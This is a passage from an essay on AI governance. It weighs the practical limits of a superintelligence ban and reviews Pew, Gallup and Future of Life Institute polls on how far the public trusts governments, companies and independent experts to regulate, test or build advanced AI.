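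A ban would also require trusting somebody. An authority would have to find violations and eventually decide whether the scientists agreed and the public approved, and it would need to pass the same four tests. The statement covers only superintelligence, so a small team that built a human-level system and stopped there would not break it. And if a small team could build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, a ban would leave the work to builders who ignore the law.

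### Whom the public trusts

Polls suggest that Americans don't much trust either of the most likely candidates, the government and American companies. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and about 1,000 AI experts over the following weeks. Among the public, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The experts' figures were not much lower, at 53% and 55%.

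Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI. In the United States, 44% trusted it and 47% didn't, which is much less negative than the earlier result. Across all 25 countries, the median share who trusted their own country was 55%, compared with 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An international project led by Washington or Beijing would therefore start without the trust of most people in many of these countries.

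In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 US adults who should test AI systems for safety, allowing more than one answer. Of those surveyed, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. This result fits the idea of embedded evaluators quite well, although Gallup didn't specify who would choose or pay the experts.

In a poll of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute ran shortly before publishing its statement, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that policy, and "proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with, so the figure probably overstates how many people would support a ban after hearing about its downsides. But only 5% wanted fast development without regulation, and wording alone can't explain a gap that large.

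All four surveys were done before the Hugging Face attack and before Anthropic decided to drop its pledge. Their questions were mostly about regulating, testing or delaying AI. A person may trust independent experts to test a system without wanting them, or anyone else, to build it.
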